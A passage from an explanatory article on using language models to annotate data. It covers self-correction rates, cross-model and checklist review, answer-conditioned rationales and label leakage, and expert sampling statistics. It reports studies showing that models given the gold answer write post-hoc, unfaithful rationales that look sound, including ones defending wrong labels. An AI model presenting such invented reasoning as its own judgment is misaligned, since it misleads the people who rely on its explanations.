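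| Model | SAT, fixed | SAT, spoiled | BBEH, fixed | BBEH, spoiled | Last Exam, fixed | Last Exam, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 | 6 | 12 | 35 | 10 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 | 0 | 20 | 38 | 12 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 17 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 | 1 | 27 | 23 | 19 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 | 0 | 25 | 3 | 16 | 27 |

On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their errors and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 14 to 30 points, except for Gemini Pro, which started at 97% and reached 100%. On the BBEH questions, accuracy fell slightly for two models and rose by 1 to 6 points for the others.

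On Last Exam, accuracy rose by 1 to 7 points for all five models, even though four of them overturned more than half of their right answers. Only 9.5% to 34% of the models' initial answers were right, so correcting even a small share of the wrong ones outweighed the losses. Many of the initial right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second attempt would not reproduce. Annotation projects rarely start from such low accuracy, so these gains are weak evidence that self-correction would help them.

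Annotations are usually hard to check. A model can check a solution to a formula by substituting in the values, but it can check whether the writer of a post is stressed only by rereading the post and judging again. Stav and colleagues had two language models score how checkable the answers are in each BBEH sub-task, and sub-tasks with higher scores tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65). Sub-tasks such as movie recommendation, which scored low on both checkability and reasoning, showed negligible or negative gains. Stress labels are probably closer to movie recommendation than to SAT.

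BoolQ has the same form as two-label annotation, since the model reads a short text and chooses between two answers. Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on it. In a separate experiment with 11 models and five wordings of the revision prompt, average accuracy fell with every wording. It fell least with a neutral wording, while prompts that pushed the model to switch its answer made more additional answers wrong than right.

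Tao and colleagues tested a task even closer to subjective annotation, in which five models rated film reviews from 1 to 10 and then reconsidered their ratings. The average squared error grew for all five, by 5% for Mistral Large and 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Crowd workers who followed the same procedure reduced theirs by 18%, but their first ratings were worse than the models', which left more room to improve. The prompt's instruction to agree or disagree with an earlier rating may have encouraged needless changes. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to revise only if they could identify a specific mistake, the average squared error still grew, but by less.

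They also measured how well the models noticed their errors. The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on the mathematics questions, but only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often on the film ratings. In two-label tasks, this ratio is exactly *c*/*r*, because every change to a wrong label fixes it and every change to a right label spoils it. A ratio of 1.6 would then make revision worthwhile only if first-pass accuracy were below 1.6/2.6, or about 62%.

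GPT-4o labels 76% to 82% of the stress dataset's test posts correctly, so it would have to be three to five times as likely to change a wrong label as a right one just to keep its accuracy the same. If it detects errors in stress labels about as poorly as the models detected their own errors in film ratings, intrinsic self-correction would make the labels worse. This inference is rough, because the film ratings use a ten-point scale and the stress task has only two labels, but it fits the mixed results of Self-Refine on expert annotation.

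Revision may still make newer models less accurate. On the mathematics questions, it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini's from 96.8% to 96.4%.

### A fresh session or a second model

One explanation for these failures is that models are worse at correcting text that appears as their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of the second success rate that disappears in the first condition:

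$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

Across 14 open models that were not trained for long reasoning, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own reply than for the same errors in a user's message. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 28% of them in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often make the correction but did not start one. Tsui attributes this to training data, because ordinary instruction datasets contain very few examples of self-correcting replies.

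The effect is much smaller for errors that models make on their own, which are the ones that matter in annotation. When Tsui presented such errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Planted errors are often easy to spot when they appear to be someone else's, but a natural error may come from something the model does not know. The blind spot also explains little of GPT-4o's poor recovery in CogInstruct, since the self-reflection prompt already presents the earlier reasoning as supplied by the user.

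*RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on logic puzzles. The model QwQ 32B flagged 17.3% of its own flawed solutions but 44.1% of DeepSeek-R1's. The comparison is uneven because QwQ 32B had failed all the puzzles in the first group but could probably solve some of those in the second. The test also contained no sound solutions, so it gives no spoil rate, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

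If a model is biased towards its own work, reviewing that work in a fresh session without the earlier conversation should help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished text | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
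| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the first and last rows is statistically significant. Song originally reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but withdrew the broader claims after finding that 92% of one run's findings already appeared word for word in the script that wrote its result files. The remaining evidence is more against a second review in the same session than in favour of a review in a fresh session.

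*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up study, tested reviewers from other developers on the same errors. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, which was not significantly better than the fresh session with Claude, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%. GPT-5.4 and Claude found partly different errors. One review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. But the pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models.

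These experiments test finding faults in long documents, which only partly resembles checking a label, but an annotation team can still use the design. In *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), GPT-4.1 labels sentences for emotion or moral content, Claude Sonnet 4 criticises each label and suggests another, and GPT-4.1 makes the final decision. The model that made the original mistake therefore also decides whether to correct it. Sending disagreements to a person would cost more but avoid this weakness.

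### Reviewing against a list of known errors

Checklist review gives the model better information than a general request to reconsider. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of checklist review for annotation. The study used 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, discussed whether new projects were succeeding. For each email, GPT-4o gave a yes-or-no label and a short rationale for each of six kinds of argument, such as the health of a project's community or the quality of its mentors. Researchers call such categories codes.

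GPT-4o did well in the first tests, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 1.00 on 120 emails that two experts had labelled. But it then applied several codes more often than expected across the full collection, so one author audited 60 positive labels for each code, 360 in all. Depending on the code, between 8% and 53% were false. The test emails had contained a higher share of relevant material than the full collection, and when a code is rare, a modest number of false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

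The audit found two recurring errors. In *misinterpretation*, GPT-4o misapplied the code's definition, for example by applying the mentor code to an email that only mentioned a mentor. In *meta-discussion*, the email's writer debated whether a criterion should count but didn't use it to judge a project. The team described both errors in a prompt for a second GPT-4o call. This call received the email, the code's definition and the first rationale, and could confirm or veto the label.

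The prompt also included what the team calls the sufficiency rule, which allows the reviewing model to veto a label only if none of the reasons for it holds up. An email can contain one bad argument for a label and one good one, and with early versions of the prompt the model tended to reject the label as soon as it found a fault. The team repeated the rule in capital letters, but GPT-4o still sometimes broke it. The team also added short warnings for two codes. In the one for mentors, it told the model to be suspicious when a writer claims to be a mentor without connecting this to the state of the project.

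The team used the reviewer on the four codes with the most false positives. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, with 60 audited labels per code.

| Code | False labels | False labels vetoed | Valid labels vetoed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market | 28 | 21 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 16 | 12 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
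| Policy compliance | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Community vitality | 7 | No review | No review | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Corporate involvement | 5 | No review | No review | 0.94 | 0.94 |

F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.25 (before rounding), with the largest gains for the two worst codes. Across the four reviewed codes, the reviewer vetoed 67 of 88 false labels and 12 of 152 valid ones. In the break-even rule, *a* was therefore 63%, the fix rate *c* was 76% and the spoil rate *r* was 8%. The fix rate was almost ten times the spoil rate, and the rule required a ratio above only 1.7.

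The wrong vetoes were unevenly spread. For mentor engagement, the reviewer rejected 7 of the 28 valid labels. Losing a quarter might be acceptable for a training set with plenty of examples, but not for a study that counts how often people praise their mentors.

The same arithmetic supports the decision not to review the labels for corporate involvement. About 92% of the positive labels for this code were already valid, so the fix rate would have to be 11 times the spoil rate for review to break even. At the average rates for the other codes, review would have spoiled slightly more labels than it fixed.

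Estimating the F1 scores required a correction, because some codes are so rare that 150 randomly chosen emails contain only about six real cases. Dunivin and colleagues used the random sample to estimate how common each code is (π) and how often the model applies it (*q*). The audited positives supplied most of the evidence on the share of the model's positive labels that are valid (*v*). Precision is then *v* and recall is *qv*/π, which gives

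$$F_1 = \frac{2qv}{\pi + q}.$$

For mentor engagement before review, π was 0.04 and *q* was 0.047. If half of the positive labels are valid, F1 is about 0.54, close to the published 0.55. The method makes good use of a small budget, but *q* for this code is based on only seven emails before review and five after.

A more serious problem is that the team used the same audited labels to find the recurring errors and to measure how well the reviewer caught them, so the results are probably too favourable. A new audit of the reviewed collection would give a less biased estimate.

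It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the review itself. The team recognised meta-discussion as an error only after the first round of labelling, so the reviewing model had a rule that the annotator model never received. Adding the new rules to the first prompt and labelling everything again might have achieved much of the same gain, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

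Dunivin and colleagues reviewed only positive labels, which made up 15% of all labels, so they avoided 85% of the calls that a full review would have needed. The reviewer can never recover a case that the first model missed, so they advise prompting the first model to apply labels generously and the reviewer to be strict. Reviewing only positive labels works much better for rare labels than for stress. GPT-4o's published precision and recall imply that it labeled about two thirds of Dreaddit's test posts as stressed. Reviewing only those posts would avoid about a third of the calls but miss more than a quarter of the errors.

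A checklist can also include examples. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a review prompt for marking names of people, places and other entities in text. The prompt includes six typical mistakes (two invented entities, two missed ones and two of the wrong type) and four correct annotations, chosen after running the model on 95 sentences that people had already labelled. Including correct annotations is sensible, because a model that sees only mistakes may treat every annotation as wrong. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) uses a reviewer to check annotations of personal data in web traffic for missed items, wrong labels and badly placed boundaries.

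For the stress posts, an invented checklist might read:

> Check this annotation for two known errors. (A) It treats a hardship the writer has overcome as present stress. (B) The verdict does not follow from the evaluation and reaction. Reject the annotation only if an error leaves the verdict without support. Otherwise return it unchanged.

The first invented draft about the grateful friend would count as error A, and the version that keeps the panic attacks and distress but ends in "non-stressed" would count as error B.

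### Choosing a set-up and stopping in time

A team with gold labels for every item can use flagged revision without putting the labels at risk. The step makes most sense when there are many possible labels, because the model still has to work out the right one. With only two, it adds little. If Wang and colleagues had skipped it, only 210 more posts, 4% of the pool, would have gone on to the prompt that contains the answer.

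If only some items have gold labels, the team should measure *c* and *r* on those before revising the rest. Suppose a model labels 200 such items with 80% accuracy, then fixes 12 of its 40 errors and spoils 8 of its 160 right answers. Accuracy rises by two points, but only the 20 changed items are evidence of whether revision helps, and 20 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time. The split would have to be 15 to 5 before chance became an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.04).

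If intrinsic self-correction fails this test, a checklist is the natural next step, since the team can build it from the errors in the same sample. The team should then test the new prompt on different items. It could also train a program to predict which items will benefit from revision. In one of Zhang's tests on BoolQ, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the items that such a program selected raised it to 86.0%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it is unclear from the records whether the program's training and test items were separate.

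The outside signal can also come from the data. The system in *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) labels items linked in a network and uses the labels of an item's neighbours to correct its own label. Of 4,787 logged changes, 56.8% produced the true label and 23.0% replaced a label that had been right.

More rounds of revision rarely rescue a poor first round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if the two rates stay constant, accuracy after *t* rounds is

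$$a_t = u - (1-c-r)^t\,(u - a_0), \qquad u = \frac{c}{c+r}.$$

Accuracy moves towards the ceiling *u*, whatever the starting point. Predictions from a single round closely matched the results of five rounds of revision across eight models and eight datasets. Revision helps only while accuracy is below *u*, which is the break-even rule in another form. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, *u* is about 87%. The model started at 89%, so further rounds would lower its accuracy towards 87%. Tao and colleagues ran up to five rounds on their mathematics questions and found almost no further gain after the first.

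Flagged revision has no such ceiling because the label-match filter protects every right label, so *r* is zero and *u* is 100%. A team that keeps asking will eventually get the gold label for nearly every item, but each further round adds more rationales that reach the right label by chance. One round is a reasonable limit for most datasets, and items that still fail can go to a person or be left out.

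## Showing the model the right answer and asking for reasons

A team can drop a post that has failed the label-match filter twice, or show the model the gold label and ask for reasons that lead to that label. CogInstruct used the second approach for 1,395 posts, about a quarter of the pool.

Dropping the posts would have skewed the dataset. GPT-4o's precision and recall on the test posts imply that about three quarters of its errors were non-stressed posts that it labelled stressed. If the pool had the same mix, dropping the 1,395 posts would have removed about 1,000 non-stressed posts but fewer than 400 stressed ones. Many of the lost posts would have resembled the one about the grateful friend, which has alarming words but no present stress. A student model needs such posts to learn that alarming words don't always indicate present stress.

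### Where the method comes from

The idea goes back to a training loop that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described in *STaR* (2022):

1. The model sees a question and a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer.
2. A filter keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For the remaining questions, the prompt marks the right answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale.
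4. The researchers delete the hints and fine-tune the original model on both sets of rationales.
5. The fine-tuned model goes back to step 1, until accuracy stops rising.

Without step 3, the loop stops improving the model, because the model never trains on the questions it cannot answer. Step 4 presents the hinted rationales as if the model had written them without the hint.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The table gives percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

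| Test | Trained on answers only | STaR without hints | STaR with hints | Training questions added by hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 | 8.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.5% |

The hints helped on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, the gain was about eight questions out of 1,319, and the version with hints also had ten more rounds of training. Hinted rationales made up only about a tenth of the final CommonsenseQA training set, compared with 26% of CogInstruct before filtering. Stress detection is a task where a model can easily be right by luck. Zelikman and colleagues warn that such tasks, which include yes/no decisions, produce many poor rationales, and they call filtering these out an open problem.

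Wang and colleagues cite STaR as proof that language models can correct themselves. This overstates what STaR shows, because STaR gives the model the correct answer before its second attempt.

### A filter that accepts everything

With the gold label in the prompt, nearly every rationale passes the label-match filter, however poor its reasoning. Wang and colleagues do not split the experts' verdicts on CogInstruct by stage, so the verdicts don't show how much this matters. A random sample of 531 annotations would contain about 140 answer-conditioned rationales, and the experts rejected 143 annotations in all. The rejections could be spread evenly, or nearly all of them could be answer-conditioned. The experts would have rejected about 46% of the answer-conditioned rationales if they rejected 20% of the others, and about 74% if they rejected 10% of the others. Recording the stage of each sampled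 item would have taken almost no effort and shown how the rejections were distributed.

There is good reason to expect more trouble in this group. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) defines a *faithful* rationale as one that has a causal effect on the model's output. A *post-hoc* rationale comes after the prediction is fixed, and it is spurious if it doesn't reflect what produced the prediction. Both kinds can end in the right answer, so you usually can't tell them apart just by reading the text.

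In CogInstruct, GPT-4o had already reached the opposite verdict before it was shown the gold label and asked for reasons. The third rationale may still be a good explanation of the gold label, but it can't be a record of how GPT-4o judged the post. The gold answer here is a one-word stress label, and *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is worst when the gold answer is short, because the model has no intermediate steps to follow and has to make up a derivation.

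### What a student model learns from these rationales

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the team behind CREST) tested whether unfaithful rationales can still be harmless as training data. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once given only the problem and once also given the answer and asked to reason towards it. They kept only solutions with the right final answer and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

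On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as the untrained model. The copy trained on answer-conditioned solutions scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, the unaided copy scored 71.7% and the answer-conditioned copy 44.4%. Length does not explain the gap, because training on unaided solutions cut to the length of the answer-conditioned ones still gave 95.0% on MATH-500.

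When the model was shown the right answer, it often stated that answer early in its solution and then argued for it. About 47% of these solutions gave the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of those written without seeing it. Lee and colleagues took the early-answer solutions, deleted only the line where the answer first appeared, and trained again. This recovered 83% of the accuracy lost by training on the unedited versions.

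The wording of the request mattered more than the presence of the answer:

| Prompt for the training solutions | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, with a request to reason towards it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first and state it last | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, with either of two neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

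CogInstruct's answer-reflection prompt, which asks for a correct process "based on the real stress state", is closest to the second row.

The last three rows are extreme cases because every solution in them is answer-conditioned. Lee and colleagues also followed STaR's recipe, using the answer only for problems the model had failed. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2% when 46% of the training set was answer-conditioned, compared with 95.2% when they left those problems out. A second model lost 1.5 points with an answer-conditioned share of 28%, which is close to CogInstruct's share.

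STaR's hints raised accuracy and these hints lowered it, probably because the models differed so much in initial ability. GPT-J could answer few of its questions and had a lot to gain from training on more of them, while Qwen3-8B could already solve most of the test and mainly learned a bad habit.

It is unclear how far the damage extends to labelling. The students trained on answer-conditioned solutions did about as well as the others on two multiple-choice tests, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is confined to tasks that need a derivation. But those students had trained on mathematics, and the study did not include any model trained on answer-conditioned rationales for a classification task, so the result is weak evidence that CogInstruct's rationales are safe. Training on those rationales could also make a student's explanations worse without harming its labels.

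### An audit of 44,040 traffic annotations

Models wrote nearly all the annotations for a 2026 competition on understanding traffic video. The organisers had one model describe each of 3,670 videos and another turn the descriptions into questions, answers and reasoning. Kulkarni (2026), in *Reason or Recite*, checked all 44,040 annotations with a program, watched a small sample of the videos and found several kinds of defect.

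Some of the reasoning based answers on sources that a trained model would never see, such as "the provided description", when the model was supposed to be using the video. Phrase matching found such references in 10.1% of the scene descriptions and about 1% of all annotations. These figures are minimums because phrase matching misses less explicit wording.

Much of the reasoning was not based on the video. Excluding scene descriptions, a third of the rationales cited no moment in it. A viewer has to check the whole clip to answer "no" to a question about whether something happened, yet 46% of the rationales for "no" contained no timestamp. Many rationales mostly restated the answer.

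Other annotations contradicted the video. Every question in one family was about a collision that never happened. Each video has 12 annotations based on the same description, so one invented event ends up in all of them.

Kulkarni had another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewrite every rationale with the video, the question, the gold answer and the old reasoning in its prompt. The rewriting had three main rules:

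- The outcome is frozen. A "yes" must stay a "yes", so the model cannot quietly relabel the data.
- The gold answer's exact wording may not appear in the rationale. A program rejects any that contains it, and the model tries again.
- The evidence section must tie each observation to a timestamp, in a single format.

The rationales also had to reach a minimum length of 220 or 320 words, depending on the task.

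| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales that cite no moment (scene descriptions excluded) | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| Median number of observations with a timestamp | 2 | 16 to 30 |
| Average length, depending on the task | 109 to 244 words | 429 to 505 words |
| Word overlap with the answer, scene descriptions | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Word overlap with the answer, video summaries | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The timestamp figures changed most, but they only measure whether a rationale follows the format. A model that must cite many moments can cite wrong ones, and Kulkarni acknowledges that nothing in the procedure guarantees that the observations are correct.

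The fall in word overlap is also less impressive than it looks. Kulkarni describes it as roughly a halving on every open-ended task, but the published figures show falls of between 19% and 55%. The measure, ROUGE-L, also drops automatically as a text gets longer. If a rationale of *m* words contains an entire answer of *n* words, its score is

$$\frac{2n}{n+m}.$$

The scene descriptions averaged 118 words before rewriting and 483 after. A 30-word answer copied whole into a rationale scores 0.41 at the first length and 0.12 at the second, so length alone could produce a fall of this size.

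The rewritten rationales did seem to help a student model choose answers. Compared with training on answers alone, training with them raised accuracy from 94.3% to 100% on 70 multiple-choice questions (four more correct) and from 95.7% to 97.1% on 140 yes/no questions (two more correct). Kulkarni doesn't report results for a student trained on the original rationales, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the repairs and how much from having any reasoning at all.

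The first rule keeps the outcome fixed even when it is wrong, a drawback Kulkarni accepted deliberately. For the collision that never happened, the rewriting model has to produce a long, well-organised rationale with timestamps that supports a false premise. The repair can make a bad annotation look more trustworthy than before.

### Hiding the answer is not enough

*Label leakage* happens when reasoning that is supposed to work without the gold label mentions or hints at it. A student model trained on phrases such as "since the label is harmful" learns to rely on a label it won't have at inference.

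Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained guard models, which classify requests to AI assistants and the assistants' replies as harmful or harmless. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each conversation with its gold labels and asked it to explain why the labels applied without mentioning them. They then read 100 of the rationales and found that they often still mentioned the labels explicitly, were repetitive or ran too long. They added three filters: text patterns that catch mentions of the label and overthinking, a check for repeated phrases, and a language model acting as judge. They regenerated rationales and repeated the process as they found new faults.

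The team does not report how many rationales the filters removed, and it lists as a limitation that it did not thoroughly check whether the rationales were correct. Text patterns can detect a rationale that names the label, but they miss one that favors the label from the first sentence without naming it.

Telling the model to hide the answer may even strengthen that hidden influence. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a visible answer steers the writing of each word. Write *Q* for the question, *A* for the answer, *R* for the rationale and *H* for the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. Their measure is the average drop in uncertainty when the answer is visible:

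$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\Big[H(\text{next} \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\text{next} \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\Big].$$

The value is near zero if the model would have written much the same text without the answer. Peng and colleagues also measured how many of the answer's words appear in the rationale and how easily a model can recover the answer from it. The table gives their scores on a common scale, where lower is better.

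| Instruction | Answer's words in the rationale | Answer's influence on the writing | Answer recoverable from the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| The same, without revealing the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write an abstract plan first, then the reasoning | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The ban slightly reduced copying but increased the answer's influence on the writing. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who can't avoid thinking of a white bear after being told not to. The analogy doesn't establish the mechanism, but the result suggests that Kulkarni's rule against the gold wording could have the same effect, since it also targets what appears on the page.

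Having the model plan first worked better. It lists steps such as "retrieve", "infer" and "evaluate", with a short note on each that leaves out results, and then follows the list to write the rationale. It can see the answer throughout. Qwen3-8B trained on these rationales scored 56.3 on a test of open-ended requests, compared with 50.8 for the neutral instruction and 51.5 for the ban. But its score on olympiad mathematics was 40.0%, down from 70.0% before any of this training. The training data contained little comparable mathematics, so answer-conditioning is probably not the only cause of the drop.

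Peng and colleagues studied long answers to open-ended requests, which give a model more to copy than a stress label does. For labels, the most useful lesson is probably to ask the model for a derivation or a plan rather than rely on a ban.

### When the gold label is wrong

All these repairs assume that the gold label is right. STaR gives an early example of a doubtful label. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the gold label is the train station. GPT-J, which had learned to expect hints, wrote that "the airport is a place where people can wait for flights" and concluded from this that the answer was the train station.

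A reader can spot that mistake at once, but a stronger model would write a better defence. Consider the Dreaddit post about the dog in hospital and the threat of eviction, where one changed vote would have made the gold label "non-stressed". GPT-4o would probably have failed to match that label twice, and the answer-reflection prompt could then have produced something like this invented rationale:

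> (1) The writer's dog is in hospital. (2) Beneficial, because the dog is getting professional care. (3) The writer sets out the costs and the housing problem calmly. (4) Non-stressed.

The steps agree with the verdict and never mention a gold label, so this rationale would pass every automatic filter described above, except perhaps a language model acting as judge. A reader would have to read the post as well to notice what is missing.

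Wrong gold labels also collect among the items that reach this step. Suppose that a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong and the model identifies the true label with probability *p*. With two possible labels, the share of mismatches in which the gold label is at fault is

$$\frac{e\,p}{e\,p + (1-e)(1-p)}.$$

In the earlier two-label example, where 10% of the gold labels are wrong and the model is right 80% of the time, the gold label is wrong in 31% of mismatches, about three times the rate in the whole dataset. The share would be lower if the model tended to make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data, but a team that sends every mismatch to the answer-conditioned prompt should still expect to generate many rationales defending wrong labels.

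### Four ways to handle a failed item

It makes sense to check a label before asking anyone to explain it. The time estimates below are for CogInstruct's 1,395 posts and assume one minute to relabel a post and ten minutes to write a rationale.

| Choice | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the gold label as suspect | The model rejects the label in several fresh attempts and a different model does too, or the original vote was close. Someone then relabels the item without seeing the old label. | Up to 23 hours |
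| Send it to an expert | The label has held up, and the item belongs to a group that the dataset would otherwise lack. | Up to 232 hours |
| Ask for an answer-conditioned rationale | The label is secure, but there are too many such items for experts to write. The prompt asks for a derivation first, and a tag records how the rationale was made. | One model call per item, plus checks |
| Discard the rationale | The label is still in dispute, or nobody can check a sample of the answer-conditioned rationales. | The item's reasoning |

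Repeated attempts can help to separate hard items from mislabelled ones. Sreedhar and colleagues ran a trained guard model four times on each training item, and it matched the gold label all four times on 85% of items. They treated items with two or three matches as difficult and gave them extra weight in a second round of training. Items with one match or none are the natural candidates for relabelling, although some will be correctly labelled but very hard.

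If a pipeline discards a rationale but the label is sound, the student can still train on the post and label alone. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model on a mixture in which half the items had reasoning and half had only labels, with a marker in the prompt showing which to output. A stress dataset built the same way could keep its hard non-stressed posts without teaching the student any reasons the annotator model made up to fit their labels.

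## Having experts check a sample

A team uses its experts' verdicts on a sample of annotations to estimate how much of the pool is bad and to train the quality classifier. Asking the experts a vague question or choosing the sample carelessly makes both the estimate and the classifier less reliable.

### A rubric with three verdicts

Wang and colleagues expected two kinds of fault in CogInstruct's annotations: flawed steps and material outside the required format. Their experts' single verdict mixes these faults with each other and with doubts about the gold label. Separate verdicts take a little longer but show what to repair, as in these three invented cases:

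| Rationale | Label right? | Reasoning sound? | Format correct? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful friend: panic attacks, harm and distress, then "non-stressed" | Yes | No | Yes | Rewrite or drop the rationale |
| Dog in hospital: calm steps that play down the eviction, then "non-stressed" | No | No | Yes | Relabel the post |
| Grateful friend: sound steps and verdict, then a paragraph of advice | Yes | Yes | No | Cut the extra text |

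Experts also need a definition of "sound". For stress, an expert could check whether the stimulus is in the post, whether the evaluation fits this writer, and whether the verdict follows from the reaction. In *From Surface to Depth* (2026), which describes a larger appraisal dataset, people score descriptions from 1 to 5 at one stage and judge six dimensions of appraisal at another. The threshold is four of the six dimensions, because appraisal is subjective.

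A short trial exposes gaps in a rubric before experts spend days on it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students applied a thin codebook to 100 political texts, and their agreement score was only 0.27, on the same scale as Fleiss's kappa. With clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, they reached 0.64. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found agreement too low for either the human or the model annotations to train a classifier. It recommends, among other things, that guidelines state whether implicit evaluations count.

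After the trial, the experts should work alone. *Thomson* (2026) recommends annotating independently first and then discussing only selected items. A third expert can settle any remaining disagreements, and the team should keep a record of the original verdicts.

### How precise a sample of 531 is

The experts accepted 388 of 531 annotations, or 73.1%. The usual 95% interval for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* items is

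$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.731 \pm 0.038,$$

which runs from about 69% to 77%. Halving the margin would take four times as many items, or 2,124.

Across the whole pool, the interval amounts to about 1,230 to 1,630 bad annotations, so the lower bound on the residual error rate, given earlier as 9.6%, could be anywhere from 5% to 14%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the experts were too lenient, the whole interval will be off, and a larger sample would not correct it.

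### Small stages and rare classes

A random sample gives only imprecise estimates for small groups. Self-reflection rescued only 210 posts, so a sample of 531 would include about 21 of them. If 15 of those were good, the 95% confidence interval for the share of good ones among all rescued posts would run from 50% to 86%.

*Stratified sampling* fixes this by drawing a chosen number of items from each group. The table compares a random draw with a stratified one, using invented rates of bad annotations. Margins are in percentage points.

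| Stage | Share of pool | Bad (invented) | Random draw | Margin | Stratified draw | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 69.7% | 20% | 370 | ±4.1 | 231 | ±5.2 |
| Self-reflection | 4.0% | 50% | 21 | ±21.4 | 100 | ±9.8 |
| Answer-reflection | 26.3% | 42% | 140 | ±8.2 | 200 | ±6.8 |
| Whole pool | 100% | 27% | 531 | ±3.8 | 531 | ±4.0 |

The stratified sample contains too many items from the worst stages, so its raw share of bad annotations is 34%, not 27%. The team has to weight each stage by its true size:

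$$\hat{p} = \sum_s \frac{N_s}{N}\,\hat{p}_s,$$

where *N* is the size of the pool, *N<sub>s</sub>* the size of stage *s* and *p̂<sub>s</sub>* the share of bad items that the experts find there. The overall estimate becomes slightly less precise, which is a small price for learning how each stage performed.

Rare labels also need to be oversampled. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) examines emotional support written by language models, where responses that endorse the user's view are less common than soothing ones. The study therefore oversampled across the range of endorsement scores before two clinically trained annotators coded 60 responses. According to the paper, this sample cannot show how common endorsement is in the full collection.

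Some faults are too rare to measure reliably in a sample small enough for experts to check. A fault that affects 1% of annotations would appear about five times in a sample of 531. If a fault never appears in *n* random items, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For a sample of 531, that would mean about 30 annotations in the whole pool.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two experts who accept most of what they see will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people sorted 25 items into "corrected" and "not corrected". The published totals imply these counts:

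| | B: corrected | B: not corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: corrected | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| A: not corrected | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 25 |

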